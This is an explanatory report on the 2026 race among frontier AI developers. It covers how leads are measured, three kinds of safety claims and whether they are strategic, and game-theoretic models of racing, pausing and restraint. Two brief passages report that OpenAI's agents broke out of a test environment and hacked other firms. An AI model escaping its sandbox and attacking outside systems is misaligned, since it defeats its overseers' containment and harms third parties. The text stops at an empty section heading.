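# The race between frontier AI developers and the strategic use of safety claims by those behind

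## The race between AI developers and what it means to be behind

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 the American frontier developers, with their models in parentheses, were Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse Spark) and Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI (Grok). Several Chinese companies followed closely, including Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.AI (GLM). Their models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. How far a company can fall behind the best model and still count as a frontier developer is a matter of judgment.

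Frontier AI developers race each other and often warn about the dangers of what they build. A common suspicion is that these warnings serve the company making them, especially if it has fallen behind and wants the others to wait. Testing that suspicion requires first establishing who was behind, on what measure and on what date. The front-runner is the developer that is ahead on a stated measure at a stated date, and a trailing developer is one that is behind it on that measure at that date. The measure and date must be specified because the order changes within weeks and differs from one ranking to the next.

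### What the developers compete for

AI developers are in a price war. They charge by the token, a chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). About a week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* listed the new Astra at the same prices. Google then undercut both with Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $15.

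Capital is the larger stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Building data centres is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and investors who have funded this construction expect their company to be near the front of the race.

Skilled staff and computing power are also scarce inside the companies, so a firm that wants to catch up has to take them from something else. Press reports collected in Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describe Google doing this. From the start of 2026, it moved researchers' time and computing power towards Gemini's coding ability, and by April it had assembled a "strike team" that directly involved its co-founder Sergey Brin. Safety effort (the time, staff, computing power and delay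 that a developer spends on reducing the risk of harm from a system) draws on the same resources. The reports show how quickly a company can redirect these resources when it feels behind, though they don't show that Google took them from safety work.

Brin made the push because better coding models, he told employees, were a step towards AI systems that could improve themselves. That prospect sets this race apart from an ordinary product race. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results. A developer whose model did part of that work would get its next model sooner, that model would do a larger part, and the one after it would arrive sooner still. A small early lead would therefore grow, because a rival that started a few months later would still be progressing slowly while the first company accelerated. Revenue could widen the gap further, as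 the better model brought in more customers, who would pay for more computing power.

There is some evidence that AI models have begun to help build their successors. In June 2026, as Axios reported, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and it cautioned that models might soon be able to produce the next generation with little real human supervision. But the share of code a model writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. If human judgement about which experiments to run is the bottleneck, a company can automate most of its coding and gain little speed. An early lead also grows only if the company gains faster from its own models than rivals gain by hiring its staff, copying its published methods and buying the same chips.

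The record so far suggests that rivals can keep up with the leading developer when progress speeds up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change falling in April 2024. If acceleration favoured the leader, one developer should have pulled far ahead during that period.

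### How briefly anyone is behind

GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. From then until early summer 2026, first place changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which draws on the work of Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

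The seven-week figure describes how long models hold first place. Companies may well hold it for longer, because a developer that replaces its own top model has not fallen behind. The gaps between models' scores are also often smaller than the measurement error. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154 with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a rival scoring two points lower might have been the better model. Scores can also change later because Epoch AI fits them all jointly. New data on one model may shift another's score even if that model's own results have not changed.

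The seventeen changes happened when people did most of the research, so they are weak evidence against the expectation that a lead will grow once models do it. They do show that being "behind" is not a fixed trait of a company.

### Why the measures disagree

Public indices are the most visible measure of which developers are behind, but their makers keep revising them. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks models on its own Intelligence Index, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September 2026. This was the highest score it had measured, five points above the best OpenAI and xAI models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Later that month, the company switched to harder tests, and the same model scored 53, tied with the newly released GPT-6 Astra. By late November, after another revision, Astra's score was 57 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*). A reader comparing Astra's September and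 November scores could mistake the effect of the revision for an improvement in the model.

The October revision changed the models' ranking as well as the scale. It gave more weight to secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which favoured expensive American models, and the scores of Chinese open-weight models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny. This bears on a familiar argument against slowing down, that China would take the lead. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come within three points of Claude Fable 5 at roughly a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Estimates of how fast Chinese companies are closing the gap depend a good deal on which tests one trusts. One advantage of the newer version is that secret tasks are harder to train for.

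Which developer is behind also depends on whether price counts. In the July figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Fable 5 but cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. OpenAI was therefore slightly behind on capability but probably ahead for customers on a budget.

Developers can also be ranked by revenue or computing power. Revenue reflects what customers already pay for, so it can stay high for months after a company's best model has fallen behind its rivals. Computing power is a better guide to the models a company can train next than to the ones it sells today. A developer can rank high on one measure and low on the other, so its chief executive can truthfully describe it as ahead or behind to suit the audience.

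Unreleased models are the hardest problem in ranking developers, because outsiders learn of them only when the developer chooses. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Partner organisations were already using it, but any ranking of released models made that March would have missed it. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) distinguished the most expensive model "available", Claude Opus 4.8, from the most expensive overall, Fable 5. A milder split in access persists. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has no such restrictions and goes only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The race to automate AI research depends on each developer's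 best internal model, which outsiders cannot measure.

### The standing in November 2026

Google's ranking shows how quickly the order can change. In July its newest model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 50 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, just below models from Meta and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, 2026). By early September Google had still not released a new flagship model. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the revised index in late October, but about three weeks later Google was third.

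| Measure, mid-November 2026 | Position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (mixed tasks) | An OpenAI model from the GPT-6.2 release second | Artificial Analysis |
| The same index | Gemini 4 Neon third, with 61 | Google |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Gemini 4 Neon first, with 58.6 | Google |
| Vals Index | Gemini 4 Neon second, with 70.9% | Google |
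| Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI |

Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims only third place for Neon on the Intelligence Index, "just behind larger, slower models". OpenAI held second, and Google's earlier model, Carbon, cannot have been first because Neon was a small improvement on it. First place therefore almost certainly belonged to Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use and which beat Anthropic's other models on nearly every test the company ran. This inference would fail if a fourth developer ranked first. Some accounts put Neon ahead of Anthropic's best released model, but they appear to be mistaken and may have relied on the coding index, where Neon did rank first.

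The rows based on a developer's own post deserve less trust, because companies choose which results to publish. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done at the command line. At almost the same time, Google called Neon "best in class" on a test of that name, a phrase that doesn't specify which models are in the class.

### Three kinds of safety claim

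A safety claim is a public statement that warns of danger, makes a commitment about the speaker's own conduct, or calls for restraint by others or by everyone.

In its April announcement about Mythos, Anthropic warned that AI could now find serious flaws in software that people rely on.

Anthropic has committed to providing Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations and to having Fable 5.2 block dangerous requests. A developer can loosen the second kind of commitment without formally withdrawing it. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% less than the previous version, but the percentage alone does not show whether this reflects fewer false alarms or a weaker filter.

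On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for restraint, becoming the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. Other calls for restraint include the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause, the essays of September and November 2026 on slowing the frontier, and "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in the summer of 2026. The petition, whose wording OpenAI helped to shape, urged the American government to back an international framework that could slow development. The signatories wrote that no company could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios likened their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if everyone slowed but whoever slows alone loses. The signatories' account of the pressure comes from people who work for the competing companies, and it also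 excuses their employers for continuing.

### Truth, sincerity and interest

Arguments about a developer's safety claim often conflate whether the claim is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker gains from it. Each question needs its own evidence, and any combination of answers is possible. A chief executive may profit from an accurate warning about a danger that sincerely worries him. Another may want the publicity and warn of a real danger that he doesn't believe in.

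Anthropic's warning about Mythos can be partly checked against disclosures of software flaws. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, which by Epoch AI's count is more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. More people searching, and other companies' models, may account for some of the rise, but it is what one would expect if the warning was right. Whether Anthropic believed the warning depends on different evidence, namely what its people said in private and what the company gave up. Anthropic presumably lost money by keeping the model from general sale for a time, which is some evidence that it believed the warning. It plainly also gained from the warning, because saying that a product is dangerously good at a task advertises the product.

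Different kinds of safety claims are judged in different ways. A warning is true or false, while a commitment is kept or broken, often where outsiders cannot see. A call for restraint cannot itself be checked, but its premises can, such as that the danger is real and that rivals would comply.

A company's warning can be true even if the company gains from it, but the gain affects the warning's strength as evidence. That strength depends on how much more likely the company would be to issue the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. If the company would issue it either way, the warning should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger, and the listener has to look at the software or the test results instead.

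A safety claim is strategic if the decision to make it, its content or its timing depends on the competitive gain it brings. Such a claim may still be true and sincerely held. The test is whether the company would have made the same statement, in the same words and in the same month, from a different position in the race. Positions change so often that the record sometimes provides something close to an answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of the need to pace development in a summer when his company was one point behind on the Intelligence Index, was ahead on price and had just found that its own agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked other firms. Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism weeks before the July ranking that put its model first. Neither company was far enough behind, at least on public measures, for position alone to explain what it said.

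## What models of the race say about safety and speed

Researchers who model the AI race use game theory to work out what each player would choose if all of them pursued their own interests and anticipated one another. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. These models can show where competitive pressure comes from and whether a developer that slows down by itself achieves anything, but they can't measure the pressure on any actual company.

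### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

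A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity is perhaps best understood as the share of the benefits that only the winner gets.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the front-runner leads the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the front-runner chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its own AI would work. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e. The front-runner wants to be as safe as it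 can while still winning, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e.

With enmity at 0.5, a front-runner that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves a four in five chance of disaster. If it is 0.4 ahead, it chooses 0.8, and the chance falls to one in five. The runner-up never wins in this version of the model, but it creates the danger because the front-runner has to cut precautions until the runner-up no longer finds overtaking worth the risk.

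This is a formal argument for wanting one developer to be far ahead, but it gives no reason to prefer any particular developer. The teams in the model differ only in capability, so any of them would be equally careful in the lead.

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous because the front-runner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, e. With a lead of 0.1, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the safety level from 0.2 to 0.1. Extra teams add danger by narrowing the average gap between the top two, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth of μ with five.

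The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. A team that knows nothing about the field gains only a small chance of overtaking someone by trimming its precautions, and it takes on extra risk in every case where it would have won anyway. Once capabilities are public, a close runner-up knows exactly how much it must cut to win for certain, and the front-runner has to cut first. Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance fairly described AI research in 2013, when people knew their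 own resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies now watch rankings from week to week, which has brought them closer to the bottom row, where capabilities are public.

The pattern has exceptions. At the lower enmity, teams that know only their own capability are more dangerous than teams that know everyone's. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

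Sharing the winnings is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model under which the winner gives part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the companies value those causes as highly as winning, a pledge of half the prize halves the effective enmity and raises the safety level of the front-runner with the narrow lead from 0.2 to 0.4. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner with that much power might refuse to pay.

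### The prize and the shared danger

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make a single decision, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that lasts for months or years. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, so each developer chooses only how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

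Models already in use carry some danger every month, and each gain in capability adds more. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both. A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends longer exposed to the danger from the models it already has. Gan adds up the monthly rate of disaster over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a disaster probability of 1 − exp(−H). Each developer has to decide how much one more month of delay must lower H to be worth accepting.

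Under a common rule, which limits every developer in the race at once, the answer is 0.0025. All three developers arrive a month later, so their odds of winning the prize don't change and the only cost is the delay in profits.

A racing developer demands far more. Arriving a month sooner gains it 0.0025 from earlier profits and 0.025 from better odds of winning, or 0.0275 in total. Its speed also endangers the other two companies, but it counts only its own losses, which are a third of the harm. Multiplying its gain by three gives roughly 0.083, 33 times the figure under the common rule.

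| What drives the developers | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, while ignoring others' losses (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, while counting all the harm their own research does | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, while ignoring others' losses | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
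| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule that stretches the race to 69 months nearly stops research on capability at first. The race ends only because total computing power doubles every six months in the model. By month 69, a 0.06% share would exceed the developer's entire starting stock of computing power. For readers who find such a rule implausible, the bottom row gives the result of a year's delay, which still leaves the risk at 47%.

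The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and reflect the group's judgement. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The size of the prize and the returns to research are also assumptions. The model's contribution is its estimate of how much slower the same developers would go under a common rule.

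It also estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize, but the estimate depends on which of the two forces is removed first. If the prize stops rewarding speed first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction in risk under the common rule. If developers first begin to count all the harm that their own research does, the risk falls to 33%, and only the remaining 39% of the reduction is due to the prize. The average of the prize's two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the harm acts as if every gain from speed, including the gain from better odds, were three times as large.

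Starting from a lower risk of disaster weakens the case against the prize. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first, 20% when removed last and 44% on average. If the risk is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes developers settle on the assumed half of their computing power. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate is 5% to 10%. Gan replies that a model of development at full speed should start from a higher figure than a general forecast. That is reasonable, but the headline result still assumes a risk at the pessimistic end of the range.

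The risk also rises with the number of developers. Two racing developers would put 11% of their computing power into capability and run a 53% risk, while four would put in 95% and run an 81% risk. The jump is so large partly because the model leaves out revenue from customers, so a developer loses nothing by diverting computing power from serving them.

Racing developers offset part of the benefit of more safety effort by speeding up. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers increased their capability research to 75%. The risk fell to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule.

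### Slowing down alone

Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows down or pauses while its rivals remain free to continue. In Gan's model, if one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would come from applying the same limit to all three.

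Most of that modest gain comes directly from the developer that stopped adding to the danger. If the other two had carried on as before, the risk would have been about 61%, so their response accounts for only four percentage points. Milder restraint does no better relative to a common rule. A developer that goes down to 10% achieves 30% of the gain from a common rule at 10%.

When one developer drops back, the other two may slow down or speed up. Each is now more likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But the two are also competing more closely with each other, so a month's lead matters more and each has a reason to speed up. In the model, the reason to slow down is stronger if the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps. If the prize is small, a little restraint by one developer makes the others speed up.

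Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint by one company. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and more firms mean more spending on speed, as in the other models. But if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This requires the commitment to be credible, and a developer that promises to go slowly still gains by speeding up again. For that reason, Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace wouldn't hold. The White House accord of September 2026 covers audits but leaves speed to each company.

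The two models agree more about common rules. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that a company may support industry-wide regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. So a company that asks for a common rule while continuing to race is not necessarily inconsistent, because if it stopped alone, it would bear all the losses from stopping and get only a fraction of the benefit.

### When a front-runner can afford to wait

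The developers in Gan's model are identical, so none of them trails. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, one of which may be ahead of the other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. When the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as capability rises further above the threshold. The trailing firm's capability does not affect this risk.

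Before any disaster, a firm earns a profit flow of exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress helps it, and β, which is smaller, measures how much its rival's progress hurts it.

Under this formula, a firm profits from a rival's restraint. If β = 0.4 and the rival forgoes 0.5 units of capability, the firm earns exp(αA − 0.4(B − 0.5)), which equals exp(αA − 0.4B) × exp(0.2). Since exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the firm's profit flow is about 22% higher than if the rival had raced. The values of α, A and B cancel out, so the percentage is the same whether the firm is ahead or behind.

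With α = 1, a firm that forgoes 0.5 units earns 39% less if it does so alone and 26% less if its rival does the same. Leaving the danger aside, a firm therefore does best when only its rival slows down.

Because the risk of disaster depends on the front-runner's capability, a trailing firm has more to gain from its rival's restraint than the front-runner does, even if both fear disaster equally. If the front-runner slows down, the trailing firm gets the extra 22% and a lower risk of disaster. The front-runner also gets the 22% if the trailing firm slows down, but the risk stays the same as long as the front-runner keeps its lead.

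Whether profit-seeking firms would pace themselves depends on how large the danger is. Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as attractive as it actually is. They compare this hazard with two cut-offs.

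The lower cut-off, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster both firms' profits grow when both race instead of keeping to the threshold. With g = 0.5 and the values above, it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the hazard is below 0.3, the extra growth is worth more than the safety, and racing is the only equilibrium.

The upper cut-off is (1 − g)α, or 0.5 in the example, which is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. Above 0.5, a front-runner gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

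Between 0.3 and 0.5, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down. In one of the paper's numerical examples, which uses different values, a front-runner earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow if it keeps to the threshold until a relentless rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but a firm that maximises profit would race.

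In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm races at full speed until it catches up. The front-runner may also race for a while, but then it pauses until either its rival or the safety threshold reaches it. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance together as it rises. The front-runner gives up its lead because it expects a safe and profitable future with a rival that will also pace after catching up. The trailing firm has no reason to slow down before then, because its racing is harmless while it is behind and a longer wait would make the pause less attractive to the front-runner.

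The front-runner keeps racing instead of pausing if capability is already far above what safety work can handle, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger throughout. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. In the worked example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cut-offs to 0.12 and 0.2, so a constant hazard of 0.4, which previously allowed either outcome, now rules out universal racing. More patient firms are also more willing to pace when the danger grows with distance above the threshold.

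### How much danger makes restraint pay

In other models, too, restraint becomes self-interested once the danger is great enough, though the threshold varies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whatever has worked well for others instead of calculating the best response. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but run a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and the final prize is far larger than everything earned along the way, safe behaviour is better for the group if p is above 1 − 1/s. It spreads without regulation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

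If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, those risk thresholds fall at 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would do better if everyone were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe, so regulation helps. Above 78%, the danger is enough to deter developers from cutting corners. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that safety rules would make the group worse off by slowing it down. In a long race, the earnings along the way outweigh the distant prize, and safe developers do better. These results rest on the assumption that harm falls mainly on those who take the risk, although Han and colleagues report that the results also hold when competitors share the harm.

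In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work) could be in a country's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of losing control of the AI. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows a disaster to be worse than losing to the other side.

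That change allows for restraint. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and both have a fairly clear idea of what winning requires. By the paper's formulas, a state whose rival pauses should pause too if it considers a disaster at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, the threshold rises to about 8.9. Between those thresholds, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, and which occurs depends on trust, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

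When one state is well ahead, it can choose to pause regardless of what its rival does, since it will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees no other chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a behavioural test from 2026, found that people playing a simplified race behave somewhat like this. The trailing firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model also races, but it poses no danger until it catches up. In the two-state model, the trailing state might win, and its haste would then endanger both sides. The paper that models the two states is a preprint without peer review. Its claim that governments increasingly fear a disaster rests on opinion polls, open letters and summit declarations, which only loosely indicate what a state would give up.

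However, high stakes don't guarantee restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the market is large enough, firms continue to race even though the expected value to them of achieving the goal has become negative. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win, as Dziuda told the University of Chicago.

### What rivals know about each other

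In the 2013 model, it is generally safer for teams not to know how their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because information affects the race differently in their model.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other to an agreement: each keeps to the safety threshold as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. This threat works only if they notice a departure in time, so Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed period before release. A firm that secretly races during that lag builds a lead equal to the length of the lag multiplied by 1 − g. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the lead is permanent.

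The worked example shows how slow detection undermines the agreement. It assumes a discount rate of 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4, with one unit of time being how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Keeping to the agreement is then worth 1.43 to each firm. Breaking it is worth 1.25 if the rival notices at once, but 1.54 if the rival takes two units of time to notice. The agreement holds up to a lag of about 0.93. With a hazard below 0.3, it would fail even if the rival noticed at once, and with a hazard above 0.5, it would hold at any lag.

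Companies that want to pace their development could therefore benefit from disclosing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator inside each company, such as METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models. The version of their analysis with hidden models assumes that a model brings neither profit nor danger until its release. But unreleased models can bring both. OpenAI's agents did their hacking during a test, and a hidden model that speeds up research is valuable long before its release.

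*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, gives another reason to want timely information. In its model, firms can't restart once they have stopped. They push further into danger when news of their rivals arrives late, because they haven't seen how far the others have come and so overestimate the profits from continuing.

The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues is mostly about whether developers choose once or repeatedly. A team that chooses only once and knows a rival is close can work out how much safety it must sacrifice, but it has no later chance to reward or punish anyone. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same knowledge to respond to a rival's restraint with their own. An evaluator's report would probably show both whether a rival was keeping to an agreement and how close that rival was, so publishing it without an agreement in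 place might make matters worse.

Publishing research is more drastic than reporting progress. If every developer in Gan's model releases its capability findings immediately, all of them advance together. Because none can get ahead and each bears the full danger its own contribution adds, they slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. Actual open releases usually come late and leave things out, which restores some of the advantage of being first. They also reach foreign competitors, who are not in the model.

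### What the models leave out

None of these models has parameters estimated from the behaviour of AI companies. The modelled firms are few and mostly alike, and they care only about their own payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to the rest of society would find pacing easier. A real developer may include people who would give up profit to avoid a disaster and investors who would not let them.

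Most importantly, the models leave out what developers say. Developers choose a speed, a safety level or a share of computing power, and their rivals respond to that choice. The models include no government, and no chief executive who warns the public or asks for every developer to be restrained. The 22% gain is what a firm would get if its rival slowed down, but the model doesn't cover whether the firm could bring that about by anything it said. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account, a commitment slows rivals only once those rivals believe it.

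A warning would also be pointless in Fudenberg and Koh's race, because both firms already know the true hazard. Actual developers don't know it, and they disagree widely about it. In the worked example, a front-runner that put the hazard at 0.2 would race whatever its rival did, but one that came to believe it was 0.4 might agree to pace. A trailing developer would therefore gain from persuading the front-runner that the hazard was 0.4, whether or not that was true.

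## What a trailing developer can gain from safety claims, and when they can be believed

A trailing developer that convinces others of a danger gains only if their response helps it. A government-ordered pause might help it a great deal or keep it in second place, depending on how the order is written.

### What a trailing developer could gain

The most obvious gain is time to catch up. Suppose a developer is six months behind and improves as fast as the front-runner. A rule that stops work only on systems more capable than the best existing one would let the trailing developer catch up in six months while the front-runner waits. If the rule stopped all training instead, the trailing developer would still be six months behind when it ended. Two companies that both call for "a pause" can therefore want different rules.

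Rules that apply only above a threshold of capability or computing power help a trailing developer more gradually. The front-runner must pay for tests and audits and accept delays, while a company below the threshold is exempt until its own models cross it. By then the front-runner may have found cheaper ways to run the tests. The advantage lasts longest if the threshold rises with the best model, because a company that stays a little behind never reaches it.

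A warning about the most capable models also affects the company that sells them before it affects competitors. A cautious bank might choose a weaker model that it considers safer. But the warning also advertises the stronger model, as Anthropic's warning about Mythos did, and a warning that frightens customers about AI in general may lead them not to buy from any developer.

Safety claims could also help a trailing developer hire. Some sought-after researchers worry about what their work will lead to, and they may join a company that says it shares their worry even if it doesn't have the best model to work on. The company would find this claim harder to fake than most, because researchers see how it behaves once they join and can leave if it misled them.

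Finally, a company can use safety as a respectable excuse for being late. If its model isn't ready, it can say that it is holding the model back for more testing, and outsiders can't tell from the delay alone whether that is true. The excuse becomes less convincing if the model turns out to be mediocre on release. The gains from hiring and from excuses are inferred from companies' incentives, and their size is unknown.

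### What it could lose

Many of the costs of complying with a rule don't depend on how much a company sells. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $60 million a year on tests, audits and reports. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $60 billion and 3% for one that earns $2 billion. But a trailing developer can be large. Google trailed on capability for part of 2026 and could have paid such a bill more easily than most of its rivals.

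Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. A higher variable cost raises prices straight away, but a higher fixed cost leaves the cost of serving one more customer unchanged, so it may do little to prices until it drives a company out or keeps a new one from entering. A trailing developer that is short of money should fear rules that raise fixed costs, even if it fully believes its own chief executive's warnings about the danger of AI.

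A ban on new releases could also hurt a trailing developer by freezing the ranking. A model usually stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a company that is behind can expect another chance to lead soon. Under a one-year ban, the model that led at the start would stay on top for about seven times as long. Customers would build their software around it, and its developer would use the revenue to buy computing power for when the ban ended.

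If a trailing developer asks everyone to slow down, investors who funded its effort to catch up may suspect that it doubts its own chances. Other investors might be relieved. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch. A company could want relief from that spending whether it was ahead or behind.

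### Raising rivals' costs

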